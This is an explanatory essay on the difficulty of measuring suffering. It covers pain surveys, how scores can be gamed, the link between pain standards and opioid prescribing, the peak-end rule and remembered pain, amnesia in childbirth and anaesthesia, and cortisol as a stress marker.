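Most surveys ask about pain or satisfaction rather than suffering. The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), a campaigning charity, tried to measure suffering directly in an online pilot survey between September 2024 and March 2025. Its 485 respondents rated their suffering at that moment from 0 to 10, where 10 meant the worst imaginable and "literally unbearable". They also rated their physical pain, happiness and satisfaction with life. Each then picked up to three conditions that had caused some of their worst suffering and estimated how much of a year they had spent at different levels of suffering.

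Suffering and physical pain had a correlation of 0.69, which is strong but leaves much of the variation in suffering unexplained by pain. Some people reported suffering at the top of the scale from depression, loneliness or childhood abuse. Life satisfaction tracked suffering less closely, with a correlation of −0.52. Respondents who currently had cluster headaches rated their life satisfaction at 5.5 on average, higher than the 4.8 for the whole sample.

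The survey cannot show how common extreme suffering is. OPIS recruited through email, social media and patient groups, some of them for people with unusually painful conditions, and respondents chose which of their conditions to describe. Many conditions had fewer than ten usable answers. The survey's estimates of how long people suffer are even less reliable. People with cluster headaches reported an average of 112 days' worth of extreme suffering (rated 9 or 10) a year. The estimate from an earlier model, based on the pain of individual attacks, was about one day. OPIS worked through a rough example with three hours of severe attacks a day, for three months a year in most patients and all year in the rest, and got about 17 days. Some of the gap arises because the survey also counted fear and distress between attacks, but OPIS concluded that people had probably rated long stretches of time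 by their worst moments.

The ratings given in the moment had the opposite fault. Of the 42 people who currently had cluster headaches and had ranked them first, 13 said the condition was making them suffer as they answered, and only four of those chose 9 or 10. Only one of the 485 respondents rated their present physical pain at 10, and that person did not have cluster headaches. People are unlikely to fill in an online form during an attack.

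### Lowering the score without helping anyone

If the warehouse started using experience sampling and promised the manager a bonus for improving workers' scores, he could buy better lifting equipment, but he could also move the prompts to breaks and evenings, when people feel better. The worker with the bad back would lose her prompts at 11:50 and 16:30. Her U-index from the remaining six would fall from 37.5% to about 17%, and her average pain from 3 to about 2.2.

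Cornelia Wrzus and Andreas Neubauer reviewed several hundred experience sampling studies and found that participants answered about 79% of prompts on average. If people miss prompts at random, the gaps do little harm. If they miss them because they are lifting, weeping or too ill to hold the phone, the worst moments drop out of the data. An employer could cause this deliberately by forbidding phones on the warehouse floor. An analyst can at least report the range of possible results. If a worker answers six of eight prompts and reports one unpleasant moment, the true share of unpleasant moments across all eight could be anything from 12.5% to 37.5%.

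Paying people to answer every prompt can produce invented answers. Arthur Stone and colleagues (2002) gave some of their 80 volunteers with chronic pain a paper diary to fill in three times a day. A hidden light sensor recorded when they opened the diary's binder. They handed in entries for 90% of the appointed times, but had made only 11% of them on time. On about a third of the days, the volunteer never opened the binder, yet most of those days had a full set of entries. Volunteers given an electronic diary that locked after each deadline made 94% of their entries on time.

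Fear also lowers scores. If the worker suspects that her manager can read her answers, she may describe both lifting shifts as pleasant, which would lower her U-index to 12.5%. People can fear reporting pain even when no one has threatened them. Sandra Ward and colleagues (1993) surveyed 270 cancer patients and found that many were reluctant to mention pain, for reasons that included not wanting to distract the doctor from treating the cancer and believing that good patients don't complain. Patients with more of these worries were also more likely to be taking too little pain medicine. Rewards can lower scores too. If the manager offered a day off to the team that reported the least pain, colleagues would have a reason to press the worker to report less.

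A change in the labels is harder to spot. If the top of the scale changed from "very strongly" to "the strongest feeling imaginable", she might halve all her ratings. Her average pain would fall from 3 to 1.5, but her U-index would not change. Real respondents are sensitive to much smaller changes. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked German adults how successful they had been in life, using two versions of an eleven-point scale with identical wording but different numbers. 34% chose the midpoint or lower when the points ran from 0 to 10, but only 13% did when they ran from −5 to 5. People apparently took a 0 at the bottom to mean little success and a −5 to mean failure.

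In all these cases her back hurts as much as it did before. Masking would be harder if the answers were kept from the manager, the times were chosen at random, the labels were fixed and the share of missing answers was published, but somebody other than the manager would have to enforce these rules.

### Pain as the fifth vital sign

American hospitals put pain scores at the centre of care after patients' advocates and many doctors argued in the 1990s that too much pain went untreated because nobody wrote it down. *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse* traces how the idea spread. In 1996 the American Pain Society, a professional body, urged doctors to assess pain as zealously as the four vital signs nurses already recorded: temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. In 1999 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, declared pain "the fifth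 vital sign" and required a rating from 0 to 10 at every visit. Unlike the other four, this sign depended on the patient's own judgement rather than an instrument.

The Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most American hospitals, introduced its own pain standards in January 2001. According to Baker's *Joint Commission Defends Hospital Pain Standards*, hospitals had to respect patients' right to pain management, assess and reassess their pain, and either treat it or refer the patient elsewhere. Baker, who was an executive at the commission, stresses that the standards never required opioids or a pain score of zero, and that the commission mentioned pain as the fifth vital sign only as an example of what some organisations were doing. *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse* reports that drug companies paid for educational material that the commission promoted, or employed people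 who wrote it.

Many hospitals turned the standards into rules that tied treatment to patients' pain ratings. Hector Vila and colleagues (2005) studied a cancer hospital where a new rule used the ratings to guide how much medicine staff gave. Satisfaction with pain control rose from 4.13 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Harmful oversedation from opioids, which can stop a patient's breathing, rose from 11.0 to 24.5 cases per 100,000 days of inpatient care. In 94% of the cases, staff had already noted that the patient was becoming less alert, which the pain rating did not measure.

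This before-and-after comparison at one hospital had no control group, so something else may have changed at the same time, including how carefully staff reported such events. But the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, also warned that overaggressive pain treatment was causing more oversedation and more deaths from failed breathing. Vila's patients may well have been in less pain on average, but the satisfaction score could not show the harm to the few patients the treatment sedated too deeply.

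Elsewhere, measuring pain changed little. Researchers at one veterans' clinic compared 300 visits before the fifth vital sign policy with 300 after it, and found no significant change in how often doctors examined the pain, prescribed something new or arranged a follow-up. Among 79 patients who rated their pain at 4 or more after the policy began, 52% received no new treatment for it at that visit. In *Improving the Management of Pain in Hospitalized Adults*, Morrison, Meier and colleagues (2006) describe a larger trial of 3,964 patients, in which a hospital's wards introduced several measures at different times. With a more detailed pain scale, doctors prescribed painkillers to 83% of patients with moderate or severe pain, compared with 66% where nurses used a single question. But none of the measures reduced patients' pain, perhaps because doctors failed to adjust the doses or patients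 turned the extra medicine down.

### Paying hospitals for the answers

The federal government later tied hospital payments to a different pain score. From October 2012, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the public insurance programme for older Americans, based part of each hospital's payment on HCAHPS, a survey of discharged patients. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' charity, patients who had needed pain medicine rated how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help. They gave both ratings afterwards, and pain was only one of several topics in the survey.

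Doctors complained that the questions rewarded them for handing out opioids. *Opioid Critics Take Aim at Pain Standards and Hospital Patient Surveys*, in Managed Care, reports that in 2016 a group called Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing asked CMS to drop the questions and the Joint Commission to revise its standards. For *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* (2020), Mazurenko, Andraka-Christou and colleagues interviewed 23 doctors and nurses at six Midwestern hospitals, and several blamed the payment policy. A nurse described patients who kept coming back to the emergency room for pain medicine: "For the sake of patient satisfaction scores, we give in". One doctor was concerned about readmissions instead. He and his colleagues tended to prescribe a 30-day supply because a patient who returned within 30 days would count against the hospital.

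These volunteers came from a single hospital system and may have been repeating a story they had all heard. The prescribing data give that story little support. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* reports a study of surgery in Michigan that sorted hospitals into five groups by how many opioids they prescribed. The group that prescribed least scored 69.5 on pain management and the group that prescribed most scored 69.1. Prescribing more doesn't seem to have raised scores, but doctors may still have done it in the hope that it would. If they did, they exposed patients to the risks of extra opioids, apparently without improving the hospitals' scores.

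CMS (2016) removed the pain questions from its payment formula to relieve any pressure doctors might feel, though it stated that there was no empirical evidence that the questions affected prescribing. It also replaced them with questions about how often staff had talked with patients about their pain and its treatment. A hospital could score well on these by talking with patients, whether or not their pain improved. CMS (2018) withdrew the new questions too, starting with patients discharged in October 2019, and decided not to publish the answers. Hospitals would then no longer directly lose points on the survey for leaving patients in pain.

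### Did the pain score cause the opioid epidemic?

Critics of the standards point out that opioid prescriptions rose sharply after 2001 and that more than 200,000 Americans died from overdoses involving prescription opioids over the next fifteen years. Baker answers that prescriptions had been climbing steadily for a decade before the standards, and that any acceleration came around 1997 or 1998. The American College of Surgeons (2019) makes the same argument, citing an increase from 76 million prescriptions in 1991 to 97 million in 1997.

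Opioid prescribing began rising before the 2001 standards, so they did not start the rise. The timing is weaker evidence that they had no effect, because nobody knows whether prescribing would otherwise have levelled off. One observational study found that opioid use increased after the standards were introduced, but it could not separate their effect from that of other changes at the time.

The economists Evans and Lieber (2023) looked further back, at how likely patients with a painful condition were to get an opioid prescription. The likelihood was flat until 1995 and then rose considerably, so the earlier growth in total prescriptions doesn't necessarily mean that doctors had become more willing to treat pain with opioids. They then compared counties, using the share of people on disability benefits in 1990 as a rough measure of pain. Counties with more pain had higher rates of fatal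 overdose after 1995, but not before. Evans and Lieber estimate that without the change in prescribing, the rate of drug deaths in 2015 would have been 50% lower.

That puts much of the blame on a change in medical practice in the mid-1990s, when the campaign for the fifth vital sign was beginning. But Purdue Pharma launched its opioid OxyContin in 1996 and marketed it heavily. The company's own research found that doctors were unenthusiastic about the drug in states that required triplicate prescription forms, and economists have compared other states with these to estimate the drug's effect. Differences in marketing can explain why deaths grew faster in some states than in others, but not the growth they shared. The campaign, the company and the accreditor all pushed in the same direction within about five years, and the company paid for some of the campaign's material, so it may be impossible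 to divide the responsibility cleanly. The survey payments began too late to have started the epidemic.

Asking patients about pain can still help them when the answers guide treatment. *Cancer pain assessment and management* (Diernberger, Clausen and colleagues, 2023) analysed a randomised trial at 19 British cancer centres. Ten of them adopted a bedside tool that asked first about the patient's worst pain and then about the type of pain, linked the answers to particular treatments and had staff check again for pain and side effects. Training took an hour at most. Pain improved more than under usual care, with no increase in opioid side effects. Spending on opioids was lower, at £17.90 per patient against £25.80, and patients were more likely to get nerve blocks and other targeted treatments. The improvement in pain was the trial's main result, while the cost comparison was added later and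 was only descriptive.

The trial measured that improvement with a rating from 0 to 10, much like the one used in American hospitals. An independent research nurse, rather than the staff using the tool, collected the ratings used to judge it, and no hospital's income depended on them. The Joint Commission has since moved some way towards this broader kind of assessment. In its current goals, set out in *Pain Management*, it asks hospitals to offer treatments other than drugs and to monitor patients at high risk of harm from opioids.

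## Can remembered suffering fall while felt suffering does not?

Part of American hospitals' income depended on a survey that asked patients about their pain after they had gone home, so the answers relied on memory. Patients had to recall the experience and then sum it up in one judgement, and they could make mistakes at either step. A hospital that wanted better scores could reduce the pain, but it could also change how a painful episode ended or give patients a drug that stopped them from remembering it.

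### The peak-end rule

In a 1992 experiment, Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes by someone going through an unpleasant experience such as loud drilling. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less bad than 2-5-8, although it was the same series with five more minutes of discomfort added. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports that the worst and last ratings together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and that adding the episode's length explained only another 3%. The tendency to judge an episode by its worst and final moments is called the peak-end rule, and the tendency to give little weight to its length is called duration neglect.

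As a rough model, remembered pain is

R = (peak + end) / 2,

while felt pain is the sum over the whole episode,

F = Σ pⱼtⱼ,

where pⱼ is the pain in period j and tⱼ is the length of that period. Suppose a nurse is changing the dressing on a burn, and the patient rates the pain every five minutes.

| What the nurse does | Ratings | Felt pain (point-minutes) | Predicted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the worst moment | 2, 5, 8 | 75 | 8 |
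| Adds 5 milder minutes | 2, 5, 8, 4 | 95 | 6 |
| Adds 15 milder minutes | 2, 5, 8, 4, 4, 4 | 135 | 6 |
| Halves the pain with a drug | 1, 2.5, 4 | 37.5 | 4 |

Extra pain always raises felt suffering (F), but it lowers remembered suffering (R) if it comes at the end and is milder than the pain just before it. The drug is the best option on both measures. But if the drug is expensive and the nurse's time is cheap, a manager who goes by patients' memories will choose the milder ending, and he won't be able to tell from those memories whether it lasted five minutes or fifteen.

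The rule also holds for people's own experiences. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed volunteers short films, from penguins at play to an amputation, and tripling a film's length had no separate effect on how they rated it afterwards. In an early study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, the procedure took from 4 to 69 minutes, but its length had no significant effect on how patients later judged it. The doctors and nurses in the room neglected duration too. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled the research and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. Kahneman and colleagues don't think people always ignore duration, and they predict it will matter when an episode lasts much longer than expected.

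### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman and colleagues tested whether the rule could lead people to choose more pain over less. Thirty-two male students each held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Some did the short trial first and others the long one. The experimenter then asked which trial they would rather repeat.

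Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the longer trial, even though it involved more pain overall. The students recorded their discomfort during the trials on a meter from 0 to 14. It read about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, then fell by an average of 2.65 over the extra half-minute of the longer one. If it fell steadily, discomfort averaged about 7 during that half-minute, so the additional pain was substantial.

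The students chose as the peak-end rule predicts. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no improvement at the end, six chose the short trial and five the long one. Just over half of the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little to do with their choice. One student muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". The meter might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, but in a repeat without it, 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial.

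Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone would have stayed in for the warming after 60 seconds in the cold water if the experimenter had offered a dry towel instead.

### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested the same idea on patients in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). They enrolled 682 outpatients at a Toronto hospital. Each patient's group was written in a sealed envelope, which staff opened only once the tube was fully inserted, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then. For half the patients, the doctor withdrew the tube as usual. For the rest, the doctor left its tip in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients didn't know which group they were in, and every minute they rated their pain from 0 to 10 by moving a marker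 on a screen.

The worst pain was almost identical in the two groups, at 8.0 with the longer ending and 8.1 without it. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 with the longer ending and 2.5 without it. Afterwards, patients rated the total discomfort at 4.4 with the longer ending and 4.9 without it. Of the patients given the longer ending, 8.3% ranked the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, compared with 14.0% of the other group.

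With the longer ending, pain averaged 3.5 over 28 minutes, or about 98 pain-minutes. Without it, pain averaged 3.7 over 27 minutes, or about 100. Multiplying the averages is reasonable because patients' average pain was almost unrelated to how long the procedure took. Remembered discomfort fell by about 10%, while felt pain differed by about 2%, which could easily be chance. For any one patient, the longer ending could only add pain, but the addition was small, since an extra minute at 1.7 adds 1.7 pain-minutes. The students in the cold-water experiment, by contrast, spent 50% longer in painfully cold water.

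The patients' later ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with their peak pain, 0.33 with their pain in the last three minutes, and only 0.10 with the procedure's duration. Most patients had taken midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, but duration predicted these ratings no better among those who had taken no drugs. A remembered rating can therefore help to show how intense the pain was, but it is a very poor guide to how long the patient had to bear it.

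Redelmeier and colleagues hoped that milder memories would bring patients back for later examinations. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of patients given the longer ending returned, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. After adjustment for the patient's history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the longer ending, with a plausible range of 2% to 96%. The difference was concentrated among patients with less medical reason to return, where 43% of those given the longer ending came back, compared with 32% of the others.

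### Twilight sleep

Early in the twentieth century, doctors in Germany began using drugs to stop women from remembering childbirth. Bernhardt Krönig and Carl Gauss combined morphine, which relieves pain, with scopolamine (also called hyoscine), a plant drug that blocks the formation of memories. The resulting state became known as twilight sleep.

Haultain and Swift (1916) followed Krönig's technique at a maternity hospital in Edinburgh and described it in *The Morphine-Hyoscine Method of Painless Childbirth*. Once labour was well under way, the woman had an injection of both drugs, then one of hyoscine alone about an hour later. Half an hour after that, a doctor or nurse showed her an object, let her sleep, woke her and showed it to her again. The dose was right if she said she had never seen it before; if she recognised it, she needed more hyoscine. The women slept between contractions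 but were generally conscious during them. Staff darkened the room, plugged the women's ears with cotton wool and took the baby elsewhere, because remembering a single cry might help a mother piece together what had happened.

Haultain and Swift reported complete amnesia and pain relief in 30 of 40 cases. They wrote that a patient with amnesia, "being unable to remember anything, says she had no pain". A 26-year-old woman lost her memory after three hours and then grew restless during the contractions. She tore her hair, threw herself about and tried to bite the nurses, who had to hold her in bed. Afterwards she remembered the birth but none of the struggle. In Germany, Gauss strapped women to padded beds because they screamed and thrashed, according to *The Use of Morphine and Scopolamine to Induce Twilight Sleep*.

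Some of this behaviour may have had causes other than pain. Large doses of hyoscine can cause delirium, and Haultain and Swift believed that their patients did not fully experience the contractions as pain. The first injection of morphine must also have given some real relief. But doctors seldom repeated the morphine, while they gave an average of eleven injections of hyoscine, so the later doses mainly kept the women from remembering. Two women who had less morphine than usual got marked pain relief but little or no amnesia, so by the memory test their treatment was inadequate.

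Another British doctor, Giuseppi, had instead given the first dose when he judged that a woman was in enough pain to need it. In 1911 he published results for 37 women. He estimated that 16% felt no pain, 27% felt very little, 37% felt less than usual and 19% felt as much as ever. Haultain and Swift pointed out that only seven of his patients were unaware of the birth, so few of them had been in true twilight sleep. Their own 75% success rate can't be compared directly with Giuseppi's 16%, because they relied largely on what the women remembered and he judged how much pain the women felt.

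An article in *McClure's Magazine* made twilight sleep famous in America in 1914. Campbell (1915), an Atlanta doctor, complained in *Scopolamine and Morphine in Labor* that nearly every expectant mother now demanded it. *Patient's Orders* (Lindenbaum, 2018), a history of the American campaign for the method, describes the campaigners as women who wanted doctors to take their pain seriously and get rid of it. The method fell out of favour between 1915 and 1920 because the drugs proved dangerous to mothers and babies. The possibility that women still suffered and then forgot their suffering seems to have contributed less to its decline.

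### Awake under anaesthetic

Modern anaesthetics can produce the same gap between experience and memory, because it takes a lower dose to block memory than to remove consciousness. At doses in between, a patient may be awake and remember nothing later. Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019) note in *General Anesthesia* that asking patients afterwards whether they were awake therefore misses many episodes. Memory loss and unconsciousness can also have different mechanisms. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review, describes a type of receptor that contributes to the amnesia caused by the anaesthetic etomidate but doesn't account for most of its sedative effect.

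The isolated forearm technique lets anaesthetists check whether a patient is awake during surgery. Many operations require a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who woke up could not move or speak. Before giving the drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm so that the drug doesn't reach the forearm and the hand can still move. During the operation, someone asks the patient to squeeze with that hand.

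In *Isolated forearm technique*, Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) combined 22 studies and found that 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. Of the 485 whom researchers questioned afterwards, only 6.2% remembered anything of the operation. Most of the studies were of low quality, and the reviewers judged 16 of the 34 drug combinations too light. The response rate is lower in routine practice. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports that 12 of 260 patients (4.6%) responded when anaesthetists tested them just after placing a breathing tube in the windpipe. Five of the 12 squeezed a second time to signal pain. None of the 253 patients questioned later remembered any of it.

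Younger adults respond more often. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, found responses in 37 of 338 patients aged 18 to 40, or 11%. They also spoke nonsense to the patients to check that a squeeze wasn't just a reflex reaction to a voice. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and only four did the reverse. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation*, nearly half of those who responded to commands also confirmed that they were in pain. None of them remembered the commands.

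In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, the anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit (2025) urges caution about what these responses mean. He points out that patients with a free forearm seldom move it until someone tells them to, though one might expect them to if they were desperate for help. They also show no later trauma. The lack of spontaneous movement is some evidence that most of them are not in great distress. The lack of trauma is weaker evidence, because a patient who has forgotten the pain may not be traumatised by it, however bad it was. Neither observation accounts for the patients who squeezed again to report pain.

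Patients can also fail to remember pain that comes just before they lose consciousness. Propofol, the most widely used drug for starting general anaesthesia, often burns as it enters the vein. In *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues (2026) followed 1,043 patients who had it at a Belgian hospital in 2025. Anaesthetists saw a reaction, such as a grimace, a complaint or a withdrawn hand, in 65% of patients. The next day only 9.8% remembered the injection hurting, though those who did gave the pain a median rating of 7 out of 10. Patients who had reacted were hardly more likely to remember pain than those who had not.

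Bellouni and colleagues suggest that many of the reactions were reflexes. That is plausible for a hand jerking away, but much less so for the 130 patients who complained aloud. The next day, 116 of them (89%) remembered no pain.

### Does forgotten pain matter?

Pain seems to be bad because of how it feels at the time, and forgetting it later can't change that. If only remembered pain mattered, a surgeon could strap patients down and give them a drug that causes amnesia instead of a painkiller without harming them, which few people would accept. On this view, every moment of pain counts, so the longer cold-water trial was worse than the shorter one, whichever the students preferred. This also explains why pain matters in newborns and people with advanced dementia, who may not remember it.

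Forgotten pain can seem unimportant to the person who has forgotten it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unsure whether he has already had ten hours of painful surgery that a drug made him forget, or is about to have one hour of painful surgery. He would rather have had the ten hours, but much of his relief would come from the pain being over. If he had been choosing a week earlier, with both operations still ahead of him, it is hard to see why the promise of amnesia should have made him choose ten hours over one.

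Memories also cause suffering, and they affect what people do next. Redelmeier and colleagues cite research in which about 20% of women who refused breast screening gave the pain of earlier examinations as their only reason. A count of every felt moment can include these effects, since dread and untreated cancer also hurt. Among patients in the colonoscopy trial with less reason to come back, one extra patient returned for every nine given the longer ending. If that ending added one to three minutes at a pain of 1.7, the nine patients together felt roughly 15 to 46 extra pain-minutes, less than half the pain of a single colonoscopy. Finding one cancer early could justify a great deal of such discomfort. But the calculation depends on a result from one part of the trial, and not everyone who returned needed another examination.

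Some would go further and let the remembering self decide, because people plan and judge their lives from memory. Kahneman and colleagues saw a problem here for informed consent. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet most people who have tried both versions may ask for the longer one. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether doctors should prolong pain if their patients will then judge the whole episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

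The consent problem is easier when the doctor can explain the trade-off. A patient who has put off screening for years might reasonably accept two more minutes of mild discomfort if it makes her likelier to return. She can give some weight to how she will remember the procedure while still counting the extra pain as a harm. A woman who asked for painless childbirth and got amnesia had no such choice, unless somebody told her that she might still feel the contractions. Bonhomme and colleagues cite a survey that asked people which states they would accept under anaesthetic, and both feeling pain and remembering it strongly influenced their answers.

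Hospitals still have to decide whether to reduce felt pain or remembered pain. Bellouni and colleagues suggest that recall may matter more to patients than the reaction itself, and that anaesthetists might concentrate on preventing pain in those most likely to remember it. A hospital that judged its anaesthetists by next-day interviews would record no pain for the 116 patients who complained aloud and then forgot. It could improve its results further by giving patients an amnesia-inducing drug just before the propofol, though the injection would burn as much as before.

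## What do cortisol and other stress markers show?

Bodily markers of stress are appealing largely because, unlike pain ratings, they don't depend on what people remember or are willing to say. The best known is cortisol, a hormone made by the adrenal glands that raises blood sugar and reduces inflammation. The body needs some cortisol even without stress, so a reading means little unless it is compared with what the level would otherwise have been.

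### From the brain to the adrenal glands

The body responds to a threat in two ways. Within seconds, the sympathetic nervous system speeds up the heart and makes the palms sweat. More slowly, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone called CRH, which prompts the pituitary gland just below it to release another, ACTH. ACTH travels through the blood to the adrenal glands and prompts them to make cortisol. Cortisol then limits the release of more ACTH, so the response normally dies down once the threat has passed.

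*Modeling pulsativity in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal hormonal axis* explains that the pituitary stores ACTH, but the adrenal glands have to make cortisol on demand. Lombard, Upton and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of ultradian pulsatility and stress responses in the human hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis*, analysed 24 hours of frequent blood samples from ten healthy people and found that cortisol trailed ACTH by about 14 minutes on average. According to Weber, Angerer and Apolinário-Hagen (2022), in *Physiological reactions to acute stressors and subjective stress during daily life*, cortisol peaks 20 to 40 minutes after a stressful event. A saliva sample taken right after five minutes of dental drilling will therefore mostly reflect the period before the drilling began.

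Cortisol also has a daily rhythm. In Lombard's volunteers it rose for about eight hours overnight, peaked in the morning and then fell for about 16 hours to a low in the evening. Their bodies released it in pulses, typically one every two to four hours. Two samples from the same unstressed person can therefore differ a good deal.

### Blood, saliva and hair

Blood tests usually measure all the cortisol in the blood, including the large share attached to proteins and inactive. Saliva contains only the free, active part. Both show the level around the time of sampling, and the stress of sampling can raise it. Kovács, Orbán and colleagues (2026), in *Cortisol in Saliva, Urine, Feces, and Hair*, point out that catching and restraining a pig raises its cortisol within minutes. Researchers can instead collect saliva from a hanging rope that pigs chew, but a shared rope gives one reading for the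 whole group. Urine reflects cortisol levels since the animal last emptied its bladder, and faeces reflect levels over the time food takes to pass through the gut.

Hair grows about a centimetre a month, so the three centimetres nearest the scalp cover roughly the last three months. *Not the Root of the Problem* notes that hair cortisol is related to a person's average saliva level over several days but not to the daily rhythm. The time of day when hair is sampled therefore doesn't matter, but other things affect the reading. Fischer found lower levels in winter and in people who used heat on their hair, and higher levels in people taking painkillers, antidepressants or hormonal contraceptives. In studies of pain, either the pain or the painkillers could be responsible for a higher level. Hair may also miss large changes in the hormone. In one pig study that Kovács and colleagues describe,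 repeated doses of ACTH did not raise hair cortisol.

Hair cortisol tends to be higher in people whose circumstances are hard. When researchers pooled 66 studies, groups under continuing stress had 43% more of it than comparison groups, though groups whose stress was over had no clear excess. The pooled results showed no consistent link between hair cortisol and how stressed people said they were. *Perceived stress and hair cortisol concentration*, the largest study of that question, found that among women in Mexico and Iceland, the fifth who reported the most stress had slightly more cortisol in their hair than the fifth who reported the least. *Hair Cortisol as a Biomarker of Chronic Stress in Community-Dwelling Adults*, a study of people with multiple sclerosis, found no link between the two, but few of its participants reported much stress. It suggests that a link may appear only when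 stress is intense and nearly constant.

### The Trier Social Stress Test

Most laboratory research on cortisol uses a mock job interview called the Trier Social Stress Test. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes the procedure. The volunteer gets three minutes to prepare, then spends five minutes telling a panel why they are the best candidate for their dream job. The volunteer then spends another five minutes counting down aloud from 2023 in steps of 17. The two or three panel members wear white coats and neither smile nor nod. A camera records everything, and the volunteer has been told that someone will analyse their voice.

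When volunteers speak and do arithmetic in front of a panel and a camera, cortisol rises to two or three times its unstressed level in 70–80% of them. Hardly anyone's cortisol responds in a control version, where volunteers stand and talk aloud about a film or a holiday and do easy sums with no panel or camera. The rise therefore comes from being judged, not from talking or doing arithmetic. Reported stress and anxiety also rise during the real test, so on average cortisol and self-reports rise together.

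Cortisol and self-reported stress match much less closely in individuals than in group averages. A stress test can make nearly everyone more anxious and raise nearly everyone's cortisol, yet the most anxious volunteer may have only a middling rise in cortisol. Campbell and Ehlert (2012), in *Acute psychosocial stress*, reviewed 49 studies comparing the two measures and found a significant correlation in only about a quarter. Man, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-systemic evaluation of biological and emotional responses*, also found the evidence mixed.

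Ringgold, Burkhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal stress assessment*, put 105 young adults through the test and a friendly version of it on consecutive afternoons. The rise in cortisol during the real test correlated at 0.26 with the total score on a stress questionnaire, accounting for about 7% of the variation. If that were the true correlation, only about 28% of studies with 30 participants would find it significant, whereas about 5% would find a significant result by chance if there were no link. Campbell and Ehlert's "quarter of studies" is therefore compatible with a weak but real connection.

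The separate parts of Ringgold's questionnaire matter more for measuring suffering than the total. The rise in cortisol had a correlation of 0.28 with worry, including worry about what other people thought, and 0.34 with thinking about oneself. The correlation was only 0.08 with distress, which covered feeling irritated or dissatisfied, and 0.01 with feelings such as sadness. Volunteers answered before and after the test rather than during it, when stress is at its worst, and this may have weakened all the correlations. Still, the pattern fits a theory that Frisch and colleagues describe, in which cortisol responds particularly to threats to a person's social standing. It also fits a finding that Weber and colleagues mention, that holding a hand in painfully cold water raises cortisol less than the mock interview does. Ranking experiences by cortisol might therefore suggest that mock interviews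 cause more suffering than physical pain.

Outside the laboratory, researchers have combined experience sampling with saliva samples and portable monitors. Weber and colleagues reviewed 104 such studies, counting both stressful events and feelings of stress as stress. Cortisol was directly linked to stress in 11 of the 25 studies that measured both at around the same time, and heart rate in 9 of 17. Poor timing probably explains some of the failures to find a link. Among studies of difficult social encounters, two that asked only about the last 20 minutes or less before the saliva sample found a link, while others that asked about longer periods did not. Most of the studies also failed to account fully for factors such as food, caffeine and exercise.

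### High without suffering, low despite it

Exercise raises cortisol, and so can excitement, so a runner who has just won a race may have a higher level than a spectator with toothache. Ringgold's volunteers had higher cortisol if they stood during the test than if they sat, possibly because standing in front of a seated panel felt more threatening.

People can also suffer while their cortisol stays low. In adrenal insufficiency, the adrenal glands can't make enough of the hormone. Someone with this condition who breaks a leg is in as much pain as anyone else, but has little or no rise in cortisol. Pregnancy may also weaken the cortisol response. *Salivary cortisol reactivity to stress in pregnancy* found a significant rise in cortisol in only 8 of 16 studies that used the Trier test, though half of the 16 had altered the procedure.

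Long-term adversity can have a similar effect. In *The effects of psychosocial stress on dopaminergic function*, Bloomfield, McCutcheon and colleagues (2019) gave a stressful arithmetic task to 17 people who had been through serious adversity, such as childhood abuse or the loss of a parent, and to 17 who had not. The first group felt about four times as threatened, but their blood pressure rose only about half as much. Their cortisol also rose less, though that difference could have been due to chance. The groups were small and differed in ethnicity. The researchers counted belonging to an ethnic minority as a source of stress, so all 17 people in the low-adversity group were white British, compared with one in the other. The study can't show which hardship, if any, blunted the response.

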